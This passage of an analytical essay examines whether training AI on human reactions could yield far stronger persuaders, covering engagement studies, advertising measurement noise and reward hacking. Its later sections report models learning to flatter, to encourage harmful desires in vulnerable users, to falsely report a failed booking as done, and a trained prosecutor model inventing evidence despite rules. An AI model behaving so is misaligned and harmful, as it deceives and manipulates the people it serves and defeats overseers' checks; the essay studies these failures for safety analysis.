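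Most of that lead didn't require reinforcement learning. The same model scored 5.59% on queries and 46.5% on categories after learning only to imitate lists built from user logs. For a task that depends on knowing one platform's users, a large archive of their behaviour helped more than a more capable general model. That may not hold for political arguments, where general knowledge helps and an individual's history has added little.

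### Chai's contest with GPT-3.5

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is the closest thing to a direct comparison of feedback and scale, though it is now several years old. It was published in March 2023 by researchers at Chai Research, which runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on novels. A much smaller reward model, trained on users' behaviour, then chose the best of four drafts, much as in the Levers experiments.

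The researchers trained three reward models, which treated a reply as good if the user kept talking, if the user didn't regenerate it, or if both were true. They tested each on a separate group of new users and compared these groups with one that had no reward model. Day-30 retention is the share of new users who chat again on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
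|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The first retention figure has a margin of 4.4 points, and the last two have margins of 4.5. These are large gains from choosing among four drafts, but they are relative. If 10% of users had stayed without a reward model, 13% would have stayed with the best one. The choice of signal also made a big difference, since the reward model that made conversations longest kept the fewest people coming back.

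Irvine and colleagues also compared training data with model size, but only for the reward model, and they didn't try a larger chatbot. Ten times as much data added 11.4 percentage points to the improvement in conversation length, while ten times as many parameters added 5.0.

Chai's next paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), compared three small chatbots, two with 6 billion parameters and one with 13 billion, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which Chai listed at 175 billion. Each small chatbot used the reward model from the earlier work. The researchers followed thousands of users in each group for 30 days.

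On their own, all three small chatbots held users' attention significantly less well than GPT-3.5. So the larger model did better in the only part of the experiment that compared feedback-based selection with a much larger model.

The three small chatbots beat GPT-3.5 on both engagement and retention only when Chai combined them. For each reply, the system picked one of the three at random, and the chosen chatbot could see everything the others had written. The combined system used about a twentieth of GPT-3.5's computation per reply. Lu and colleagues credit the variety that comes from combining chatbots with different strengths. Because the random choice involved no further learning from users, the result is better evidence that variety helps than that training on user feedback does.

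The evidence is also weak in other ways. GPT-3.5 was a general-purpose model, while the small chatbots had extra training for conversation. The paper gives the group size as at least 10,000 users in one place and 5,000 in another. It plots retention without stating the percentages, and the scale of its fitted figures is unclear. Read literally, those figures imply that the blend kept more than five times as many users as the weakest chatbot by day 20. The earlier paper still has the letter X in place of some results. Chai also had a commercial interest in both findings, because it earns money when people keep using its app and saves money if small models are good enough.

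Later work at Meta supports Chai's first finding on a different product. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter assistant partly on the heart reactions that users can leave on its replies. In a live test, a version trained with a low weight on these reactions received 9.7% more hearts than a version trained without them, and a version trained with a higher weight received 28% more.

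The 28% gain in hearts is a rise from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies. The stated uncertainty is probably too small, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent even though one person can send many. The second version also scored 16% lower on helpfulness and had learned to say goodbye more often, since goodbyes tend to earn hearts. The researchers didn't report whether more people came back.

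Neither of Meta's chatbot studies tested its model against a larger one with live users. In the closest comparison, which Nie and colleagues ran before launch, annotators chose between replies from their model and from GPT-4o. Their third version won 37.4% of the time and their seventh won 46.2%, so several rounds of training closed most of the gap with a strong general model but did not put the smaller model ahead.

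### How far this is from a "far stronger" persuader

In live use, models trained by reinforcement learning on clicks or predicted purchases have done about 4% to 7% better than similar fine-tuned models. That gain is modest for companies with enormous audiences and good reasons to increase it. Some gains were larger, such as Chai's 30% in retention and the 45% in Meta's email test, but both came from choosing among drafts without changing the model that wrote them.

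None of these studies measured a change in belief, so converting their gains into compute requires a strong assumption. If training on live reactions raised opinion change by the same proportion as AdLlama raised clicks, the 10.6pp effect of the frontier models of May 2025 would become 11.3pp. At the Levers slope, about three times the compute would produce the same gain. To match a 100-fold increase in compute, the threshold suggested earlier for "far stronger", training on live reactions would have to raise opinion change by about 30%.

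One round of this kind of training therefore falls far short, but four rounds of 6.7% would reach 30% if each built fully on the last. The prediction of far stronger persuaders depends on whether gains keep compounding. Seven of Meta's eight releases succeeded, which is the best sign that they can, at least for engagement. But each test lasted a week, so a lift could have come from novelty and faded later. Each test also compared a new version with the one then in use, and the published tests include no direct comparison between the last version and the first.

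## How far does noisy measurement limit optimization against human responses?

Gains can compound over several rounds only if the operator can tell whether each new version persuades better than the last. That is hard when a message has a small effect and people's reactions vary widely for other reasons. Even advertisers, who have large audiences and a strong interest in knowing, often can't tell whether an ad pays for itself.

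### Why advertising returns are hard to measure

*The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 large field experiments in which American retailers and financial firms spent $2.8 million on online ads. Most campaigns reached millions of people, but the median confidence interval for the return on investment was still over 100 percentage points wide. A company whose campaign seemed to break even could have lost half its money or made a 50% profit.

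An earlier version of the paper shows why. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, worked through a campaign with the median figures from the retailers' experiments:

1. The ads cost $0.14 per person, and the retailer keeps half of any extra sales as gross profit.
2. To earn a 25% return, the ads must bring in $0.175 of gross profit per person, which takes $0.35 of extra sales.
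3. The average person spends $7 with the retailer during the campaign. But people buy rarely and spend a lot when they do, so individual spending has a standard deviation of $75.
4. The effect of a very profitable campaign is therefore only 0.0047 standard deviations (0.35/75).

With two million people split evenly between ads and no ads, the expected effect is 3.3 times its standard error, enough to distinguish it from zero. With 200,000 people, the effect is about the same size as its standard error, and the retailer would fail to detect it 74% of the time.

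Most business decisions require knowing more than whether an ad had an effect. Ten of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a campaign that broke even from one that had no effect. Only three could distinguish a 50% return from breaking even, and the median experiment would have needed nine times as many people to do so. None could distinguish a 10% return from breaking even, which would have required the median retail experiment to be 61 times larger.

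Choosing between two ads that cost the same raises the same difficulty, because the operator has to detect a difference in returns. Lewis and Rao also found that similar firms in the same industry spend vastly different amounts on advertising, as one would expect if firms learned little from the results. They caution that the findings may not apply to small firms or new products. A company that sells almost nothing before its campaign has much less background noise in its sales.

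### How many people a comparison needs

The same reasoning gives a general formula for comparing two versions of a message. Suppose n people receive each version, individual responses have variance σ², and the true difference between the versions is d.

1. The measured difference has a standard error of √(2σ²/n).
2. At the usual 5% significance level, the operator accepts a difference as real only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors.
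3. For 80% of tests to pass that mark, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total.
4. Setting d = 2.80 × √(2σ²/n) and solving for n gives the number of people per version:

n ≈ 15.7 × σ²/d²

Halving the difference between two campaigns quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. For Lewis and Rao's typical retailer, a campaign with a 25% return brings in $0.07 more sales per person than one that breaks even. Telling the two apart takes about 18 million people per campaign.

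Survey attitudes are far less noisy than purchases, mainly because the operator can ask people's opinions beforehand and adjust for them. In the March experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the standard deviation after this adjustment was about 15 percentage points. A difference of 1 percentage point is therefore 0.067 standard deviations. That is 14 times the effect of the retailer's profitable campaign in the same units, so detecting it takes about 1/200 as many people.

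The table prices these comparisons at $20 an hour, the rate assumed in *Risks from AI persuasion*, or $3.33 for a ten-minute conversation. The first and third rows show the gains from the Levers reward model on open and commercial models.

| True difference | People per version | Cost of testing both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 2.32pp | 660 | $4,400 |
| 1pp | 3,500 | $24,000 |
| 0.63pp | 8,900 | $59,000 |
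| 0.3pp | 39,000 | $260,000 |
| 0.1pp | 350,000 | $2.4 million |

Without the earlier rating, the spread would be closer to 30 points, and every figure would be four times as high. The required sample also grows as a loop succeeds. If each round adds half as much as the one before, confirming each gain takes a sample four times as large as the last.

However, an operator can release whichever version did better without meeting a scientist's standard of proof. Choosing the better version 80% of the time takes only about 1.4 × σ²/d² people per version, an eleventh as many as the scientist's standard requires. That is roughly 320 people for a difference of 1pp, 3,500 for 0.3pp, and 1.6 million for the retailer's two campaigns.

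Such an operator would make frequent mistakes but still improve, only more slowly. Suppose each new version is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one by the same amount. Choosing correctly 80% of the time would then capture 60% of the gain from perfect choices. Without the larger test, though, the operator can't be sure how much progress it has made.

### Why ordinary records can't replace experiments

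An operator with too few test subjects might turn to its records of everyone who saw a message in ordinary use. These records cover many more people, but those who see an ad usually differ from those who don't. If they would have spent 10% more without the ad, the retailer in the example would measure an extra $0.70 per person that the ad didn't cause, twice the effect of its profitable campaign. Lewis and Rao cite an article by the president of the data company comScore, who recommended this comparison and reported a 300% improvement among people who had seen the ads.

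In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tested whether better statistics could solve the problem. They collected 1,673 results from 663 randomized comparisons between a test group and a control group in Facebook campaigns. Each result measured one outcome, such as page views or purchases. The median comparison had 7.4 million people.

The researchers then tried to recover the same effects without the control groups, by comparing people in the test groups who had seen the ads with those who could have seen them but hadn't. They adjusted for over 5,000 facts about each user, such as age, interests and past purchases. One method, matching, compared people who had been about equally likely to see the ad. The other, double machine learning, also predicted how likely each person was to act.

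The table shows the median lift, the percentage by which ads raised the rate of an action among the people who saw them.

| Outcome | Randomized experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying or signing up | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method's estimates differed significantly from the experiment's results about three quarters of the time. Facebook's delivery system picks people who seem likely to respond, and it uses details of each ad auction that the company doesn't keep. A larger archive missing the same details would make the estimates more precise without correcting the error.

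The randomized tests worked much better, and 70% of them found a statistically significant effect. This is more hopeful than Lewis and Rao's result, but Gordon and colleagues included only campaigns with at least a million people in the test group, and only outcomes with at least 5,000 recorded actions in that group. They also asked only whether the ads had an effect, which is easier to determine than whether the ads were profitable or which of two ads was better.

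Chatbot companies face the same problem if they search old chats for users who say they have changed their minds. Those users may have been half convinced when they arrived, or may have asked about subjects where people change their minds easily. But a company can randomly assign users to different versions of its chatbot, which makes the comparison fair without thousands of adjustments.

### When two ads reach different people

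Even a randomized test can mislead if a platform's algorithm decides who sees each version. In an A/B test on Meta, each person is randomly made eligible to see one of two ads. The delivery system then shows each ad to the eligible people it predicts are most likely to respond to it, so the two ads can reach different audiences, which researchers call divergent delivery.

Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, use invented data to show how the better ad can lose an A-B test. One ad relies on words and the other on numbers, and the audience consists of "poets" and "quants". The words ad has a larger effect on both groups.

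| | Words ad | Numbers ad |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on poets | 12 | 8 |
| Effect on quants | 31 | 29 |
| Share of quants among people reached | 42% | 74% |
| Average effect in the test | 20 | 24 |
| Average effect if both ads reached 57% quants | 23 | 20 |

The numbers ad wins because the algorithm shows it mostly to quants, who respond strongly to either ad. The advertiser sees only the averages and can't tell who is a poet and who is a quant. Adding more people to the test would make the advertiser more confident in the wrong ad. Adding a control group for each ad doesn't help either, because it gives each ad's true effect on its own audience, and the audiences still differ.

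Braun and Schwartz saw divergent delivery in 2018, when they tested job ads for the City of Detroit on Facebook and Instagram. Over three weeks, the ads reached 96,150 people. Women made up 52.2% of those who saw the domestic violence unit ads, which mostly pictured women, but only 47.4% of those who saw ads with a male patrol officer in the foreground. A five-point gap in one trait might not change a result much, but the algorithm also selects people on unreported traits, where the gaps could be larger.

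A much bigger study, *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025), found the same pattern. It compared audiences in 181,890 of Meta's A/B tests on traits such as age, phone type and the company's internal measures of users' interests. The two audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations in 22% of these comparisons, but in only 0.16% of comparisons from 3,204 tests of ads against no ads.

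Four of the study's five authors work for Meta at least part-time, and they describe divergent delivery as a deliberate feature. An advertiser usually wants to know how an ad will perform once the delivery system has found its best audience, and the A/B test measures that. Burtch and colleagues also found no imbalance when both versions had the same goal, target audience, budget, bidding strategy and placement. But only three tests in the whole sample met all these conditions, so the researchers found 17 more by searching two years of tests and ran one themselves.

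The harm therefore depends on how the operator uses the result. An advertiser who runs the winning ad on the same platform gets roughly the result the test measured. An operator who uses many such results to teach a model what persuades people may instead teach it, in part, which messages the algorithm shows to receptive people. This could have affected AdLlama, because its training pairs came from ordinary Facebook campaigns. Email senders and chatbot companies can avoid the problem by randomly assigning who gets each version.

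### Can anyone train a model to persuade?

Some forum writers argued in 2026 that post-training can't make models much more persuasive because nobody can measure at scale how persuasive a reply was. Models have improved quickly in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but there is no such way to check whether a reply changed someone's mind. Other writers accept that measurement is possible but expect good data to be extremely expensive. They point out that today's models get almost no practice trying to influence real people and seeing what happens.

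The objection is right about single conversations. Suppose one reply is 2 percentage points more persuasive than another, and opinions vary by 15 points for other reasons. If a different person sees each reply, the one who sees the more persuasive reply will shift more only 54% of the time.

A reward model can pool evidence across conversations to learn which features make replies persuasive, so it doesn't have to rank each pair of replies on that pair's evidence alone. If researchers spread 56,283 conversations, the number used for the Levers reward model, evenly over 1,000 messages, each message would get about 56. The standard error for a single message would be 2pp, too large to identify good messages reliably. But if half the messages contained a statistic, researchers could use the same conversations to detect a difference as small as 0.35pp between messages with and without one.

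The advantage also holds for many features at once. In a simple linear model, the typical error in predicting a message's average effect is

σ × √(m/N)

where m is the number of features and N is the number of conversations. With 100 features, 56,283 conversations and a spread of 15 points, the error is about 0.6pp, however many different messages there are. A fine-tuned language model is far more complicated, but it gains from pooling in the same way. It can also score a new message that nobody has seen, provided that the message resembles earlier ones in the ways that matter.

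Pooling reduces noise but doesn't remove bias. A chatbot may cite more statistics to people who ask for them, and those people may be easier to persuade with any argument. A reward model could then overrate statistics. The Levers reward model's input included the conversation so far, which should have helped it distinguish the effect of an argument from the openness of the listener. The researchers also tested its choices on new people, randomly assigned to conversations with or without the reward model. If it had learned only to recognize people who are easy to persuade, using it would not have made those conversations more persuasive.

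Results from ads show that a reward model can be useful even if it often misjudges which of two messages is better. AdLlama's reward model picked the better text only about 57% of the time, yet reinforcement learning on its scores led to 6.7% more clicks. This doesn't answer the objection about belief, though, because clicks are plentiful, and the forum writers say persuasion lacks a plentiful signal.

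The Levers experiments are more relevant because their training signal was a measured change in opinion. The reward model's gain on open models is some evidence that such training can work. But its gain on commercial models was small, and some of both gains may have come from GPT-4o's own judgement rather than the human data.

Cost is a weaker objection, at least for opinions measured right after a chat. At $3.33 each, the 56,283 conversations would have cost about $190,000, less than half a percent of the estimated cost of GPT-4's training compute. $100 million would buy 30 million conversations, enough to detect a difference of 0.015 percentage points between two halves of the data. At that scale noise would hardly matter, and progress would be limited by how much the candidate replies actually differ in persuasiveness and whether the reward model can recognize the better ones.

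More data may not help much with that second problem. In the Upworthy headline tests, using 70% of the archive instead of 20% raised one model's accuracy only from 44% to 46%. If noise alone had caused its errors, 3.5 times as much data should have cut them almost in half. The model may have failed to capture what made some headlines work, or success may have depended on the day's news.

Developers can also look for a cheaper signal than live conversations. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used reinforcement learning to make small models more persuasive in artificial environments built from records of people persuading one another.

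### Fast proxies and slow outcomes

An operator can usually get a lot of feedback quickly or measure the outcome it cares about, but not both. People click within seconds but buy days later, if at all. For a rare yes-or-no action with rate p, the variance is roughly p, so detecting a relative improvement of r takes about 15.7/(p × r²) people per version. If one click in fifty leads to a purchase, detecting the same relative improvement takes about fifty times as many people for purchases as it does for clicks, which is why AdLlama's developers chose clicks.

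A click can also be a poor guide to whether an ad worked. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (Gordon, Jerath and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which eBay stopped its Google search ads in some cities and kept them in others. The ads' measured return was −63%, although the company had believed they were bringing in sales. Most people who would have clicked on an ad used eBay's free link in the search results instead. The car site Edmunds, which ranked lower in search results, lost half of its paid traffic in a similar test, so clicks were much less misleading there.

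The next table applies the sample-size formula to several outcomes. The differences are illustrative, though most are close to effects described above. The fourth row assumes that 40% of the difference in opinion remains after a month, about the same share of GPT-4o's effect that remained in the Levers follow-up.

| Outcome | True difference | People per version | When the operator knows |
|---|---|---|---|
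| Opening an email | 20% or 21% | 26,000 | Within hours or days |
| Clicking on an ad | 3.1% or 3.3% | 120,000 | Almost at once |
| Opinion after a conversation | 1pp | 3,500 | Within minutes |
| The same opinion a month later | 0.4pp | 22,000 | After a month |
| Retail sales | $0.07 per person | 18 million | After about two weeks |
| Vote choice, with or without an ad | 0.015pp | 170 million | After the election, if ever |

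Large email senders and ad platforms can easily reach the numbers in the first two rows. Measuring opinions right after a conversation takes the fewest people, but it requires a survey, which a research group or a well-funded campaign can pay for. A chatbot company could survey a small share of its users, although those who answer might not be typical.

The same organizations could also optimize for lasting beliefs, but much more slowly. An operator who waits a month before each update can complete only about twelve rounds a year. The operator must also get people to come back, and those who do may differ from those who don't. In the comparison with expert humans, the AI's effect on attitudes fell from 12.9pp to 1.9pp by the later survey. If a 1pp difference between two versions shrank in the same proportion, detecting it would take over 160,000 people per version.

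For purchases, the largest platforms have two advantages. The first is that control groups cost them very little. When Facebook withholds an ad from someone in a control group, it shows the runner-up in the auction instead and loses only the difference in price, whereas an advertiser that withholds a profitable ad loses the sales it would have produced.

The second is that a platform can pool results across thousands of advertisers. Hermle and Martini (2022), in *Valid and Unobtrusive Measurement of Returns to Advertising through Asymmetric Budget Split*, describe how LinkedIn does this for paid job listings. It divides its users into two random halves, makes two copies of each listing, and randomly chooses which half gets the copy with the larger budget. By comparing the copies, LinkedIn can measure how many extra applicants the extra money brought without hiding the listing from anyone.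 The result is an average over many listings, so it can be precise even when each listing's data are very noisy.

A platform could pool data in the same way to learn which kinds of message sell, even if no single advertiser could tell which of its own ads was better. Lewis and Rao likewise expected experiments to favour very large firms, because only those firms have enough customers to get reliable feedback on sales.

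Even the largest platforms can't measure an ad's effect on votes well enough to optimize for it. The figure in the table assumes, as Hewitt and colleagues' simulations did, that an ad's effect in the field is about a hundredth of its effect in a survey. The test would need two groups of 170 million people, which together are about the population of the United States, and comparing two ads would take more. Knowing each voter's party and past behaviour would reduce the number, but the ballot is secret, so the operator never sees how an individual voted. A campaign has to optimize for survey responses and hope that the same messages win votes.

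## What does a model learn when human reactions are its reward?

The only outcomes an operator can measure quickly are reactions, such as clicks, ratings and survey answers. People may react well to a sound argument, but also to a compliment or an invented statistic they can't check. Training on reactions makes a model more likely to use whatever gets a good reaction, whether or not it is honest.

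Reward hacking occurs when a system does well on a proxy at the expense of the goal behind it. The Meta assistant that learned to say goodbye because it was rewarded with heart reactions is a harmless example. But flattery and falsehoods can do real damage, and collecting more feedback doesn't necessarily correct them.

### Why stronger optimization widens the gap

Live human responses will correct a reward model that overrates messages people dislike, as Meta's email ranker seems to have done in its later rounds of refinement. But if people like a message because it flatters them, new responses will confirm that it works, so collecting more of them doesn't correct for weaknesses in the people who respond.

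The selection formula shows how the problem grows. Suppose the reaction to a reply is h + g, where h comes from good reasons and g from anything else that works, such as flattery. If the two vary independently between drafts, with standard deviations σ_h and σ_g, choosing the draft with the best reaction out of k raises them by

h: E(k) × σ_h²/√(σ_h² + σ_g²)

g: E(k) × σ_g²/√(σ_h² + σ_g²)

If the spread across drafts is 1pp for better reasons (h) and 0.5pp for flattery (g), the best of 12 drafts gains 1.46pp from better reasons and 0.36pp from flattery. The best of 1,000 gains 2.90pp and 0.72pp, so the gap between the reaction and the honest part of it doubles. If each point gained by flattery did more than four points of harm, selecting from more drafts would leave people worse off while their measured reactions kept improving.

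Testing the winner on new people would expose a lead that came from luck, but it wouldn't reveal any of this, because flattery works on the new people too.

Over many rounds of training, g can also grow faster than h. A product has a limited number of real advantages, but a salesperson can invent any number of others. Once a model uses the honest material well, most further improvement may have to come from something other than honest material.

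Whether this counts as a failure depends on the operator's goal. A company that wants satisfied customers is worse off when its chatbot flatters them into bad decisions. But a propagandist who only wants to change people's minds gets what the training rewarded, while the listeners are harmed.

### Training on simulated users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a chatbot on its users' ratings to see what it would learn. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, users talked with the latest version and gave it positive or negative feedback, like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model to write more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated.

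The users were simulated. Another language model, usually a copy of Llama 3 8B, played each of them and predicted how that person would rate a reply. The researchers created four kinds of conversation in which a harmful reply could earn a better rating than a good one:

| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Supporting a harmful desire | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
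| Booking a ticket with a broken tool | Not mentioning the error | To report a booking that didn't exist, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice, such as trying smoking | The user taking the risk and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

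Many real users would give a chatbot a bad rating for encouraging a drug habit, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population in which only some users rewarded such encouragement. A short background text hinted whether each user was independent, or gullible and dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful desires while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still learned this when the background texts didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

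A chatbot earns the highest reward in such a population by encouraging only the vulnerable 2%. It would lose the approval of the other 98% if it encouraged everyone, and of the 2% if it encouraged nobody. A comparison of average ratings would make this targeting look like a small improvement, because overall approval would rise by only two percentage points even if every vulnerable user switched from a thumbs-down to a thumbs-up.

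Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually knows nothing about them, whereas a chatbot's users reveal a lot about themselves as they talk. In the Levers experiments, personalization added only 0.43 percentage points on average, but the effect could be much larger for a vulnerable minority. If personalization moved 2% of people by an extra 21 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average would be about the same.

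### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety examples into each round of training. The chatbot's harmful behaviour in therapy conversations barely declined, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. But its scores improved on public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language, so the safeguard made a harmful model look safer. These tests were also poor at detecting the problem. The model that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than the original, presumably because the test questions didn't resemble messages from a vulnerable user.

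The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini check the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was reliably best. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from learning to claim that a failed booking had succeeded. Instead, the model learned to discourage users from travelling, for example by questioning their choice of destination. The filter was less likely to catch this.

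These experiments show that training can teach a model to find and exploit a vulnerable minority of users if the conversation reveals who is vulnerable. They don't show how many real people would respond like the simulated users, because the researchers chose which replies would earn good ratings. The researchers also describe the set-up of the risky-choice conversations as unrealistic. For evidence from real people, they cite work by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human ratings can teach a model to mislead the raters about whether its answers to factual and coding questions are correct.

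### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered users. The company's account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a model that also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. (The March version of GPT-4o in the Levers experiments was an earlier release.)

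OpenAI trains its chatbots by reinforcement learning with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier chats and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

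The update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good results with users.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured users' ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the model, and the new reward had trained the model to get good ratings. A test based on the same reactions as the training can show whether the training worked, but not whether it had the right goal. The expert testers noticed something because they judged the answers by a different standard.

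OpenAI released the update to users on 24 and 25 April. Late on 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. If 2% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users at the time were as vulnerable as Williams and colleagues' simulated minority, that would be 10 million people.

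The former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones OpenAI wanted. OpenAI had already published guidelines against sycophancy in its models. The case is strong evidence that a flattering model can pass a live test, but weaker evidence about what caused the flattery. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed.

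OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good, and to add sycophancy to its pre-release tests. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI also trained GPT-5 against sycophancy by scoring answers for it and using the score as a reward. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. These improvements are large, but if OpenAI measured them with the scorer it used in training, they may overstate the change users would notice.

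OpenAI later worked on related harms. The *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 2025 update reduced inadequate responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. By September 2026, the company was also testing for emotional reliance among users under 18, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI's models should not encourage dependent relationships with users of any age.

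Chatbots are still sometimes sycophantic. In May 2026, the software developer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's figures for conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The figures don't measure how much of this came from training on human ratings.

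### A prosecutor trained to convince a juror

OpenAI wanted to satisfy its users rather than change their minds. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, published in October 2026, Boyi Wei and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Princeton rewarded a change of belief directly. They turned 1,221 criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913 into a game between two language models, one playing a prosecutor and the other a juror.

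The prosecutor had a fixed list of trial evidence that the juror couldn't see, and instructions to present it honestly. The fixed list let the researchers check whether the prosecutor had made something up. The prosecutor wrote three messages of about 500 words, and after each one the juror gave a probability that the defendant was guilty. A "stubborn" juror started at 10% and a neutral one at 50%. The prosecutor's reward was the juror's final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

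The prosecutors were versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the smaller one moved the stubborn juror by 0.86 on average, up from 0.49 before training. The larger one's average rose from 0.37 to 0.86. The largest possible shift was 0.90, so by the end the juror thought the average defendant was 96% likely to be guilty, however weak the real evidence was.

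Invented evidence rose from about one claim per game to more than six. In one case about a stolen bag of clothes, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note that wasn't in the evidence and video surveillance from a pub, although the trial took place before 1914. It also told the juror that the evidence put the probability of guilt above 90%. The model fabricated more often when the juror was harder to convince. Almost every game with the stubborn juror included at least one fabrication, compared with 73% of games with the neutral one.

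After training, the 8-billion-parameter model also more than doubled its fabrications in two games it had not trained on. In one, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist advises a patient.

Training made the prosecutor model more likely to invent evidence and worse at telling invented evidence from real evidence. The model didn't always seem to recognize its own inventions as false. When Wei and colleagues asked it whether its invented claims were true, later versions accepted more of the same false claims than earlier versions had. All versions made more mistakes when the question came in the middle of a trial.

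### What reduced the fabrication

Listing permitted and forbidden tactics in the instructions did not stop the models from using forbidden ones. Before training, it reduced their use by 14% in the 8-billion-parameter model and 6% in the 4-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning on honest examples helped more, but reinforcement learning soon undid most of the benefit. Sometimes a model wrote in its reasoning that a tactic was forbidden, then used it in its next message.

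Teaching the model to spot fabrications didn't help much either. It learned to recognize them almost perfectly but kept using about as many forbidden tactics as before, because the reward for using them hadn't changed.

Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each kind of forbidden tactic used in a game cut forbidden tactics by more than half after 200 steps. Combining this penalty with clear rules and honest examples written by GPT-5.4-mini worked best, cutting forbidden tactics by 72% for the smaller model and 61% for the larger. The penalty reduced pressure tactics more than distortions of fact.

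Models trained with the safeguards were also less persuasive than models trained without them. With all the safeguards, training raised the belief shift by 31% for the smaller model and 48.5% for the larger, compared with 76% and 132% without them. The instructions differed, so the comparison is rough, but the restricted models seem to have gained only about 40% as much. OpenAI had a reason to accept such a loss, because flattery was bad for its product, but an operator who cares only about results has no such reason.

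### Does fabrication persuade real people?

The juror in these trials was unusually easy to fool. Its instructions said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so an invented witness could be as convincing as a real one. The juror was also a language model that had to answer with a number, so a prosecutor's claim of "over 90%" might have influenced it more than it would influence a person. The results were similar with a second model as the juror, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but no human took part.

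Honest tactics earned high rewards as well. Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games and compared the juror's final belief when the prosecutor did and didn't use each of 42 tactics, adjusting for the case and the prompt. Distorting evidence, inventing it and telling the juror what to believe were among the tactics most strongly linked to belief change. But logical argument and anchoring (setting a reference point early on) also had positive links. Rewarding belief change doesn't in itself favour dishonesty. A model can learn whichever successful tactic it finds first, and inventing a witness may be easier than building a better argument from little evidence.

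The labels are debatable too. The researchers counted time pressure and appeals to guilt or fear as acceptable, but counted stating a probability of guilt as coercion. Inventing evidence is the clearest violation on their list, so the rise in fabrications is a firmer result than the overall count of forbidden tactics.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' Levers experiments with real people, telling Llama 3.1 405B to fabricate did not make it more persuasive (−0.73pp, p = 0.157). That p-value implies a 95% interval from about −1.7pp to 0.3pp, so the instruction is very unlikely to have a large benefit.

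However, the instruction hardly changed what the model wrote. In a conversation with 20 claims, it added about half a false claim, while the trained prosecutor added at least five. Llama also had no feedback on which false claims people believed, whereas reinforcement learning would have kept the ones that worked. The test shows that asking a model to make things up doesn't make it more persuasive, but a model might still learn to lie effectively through practice.

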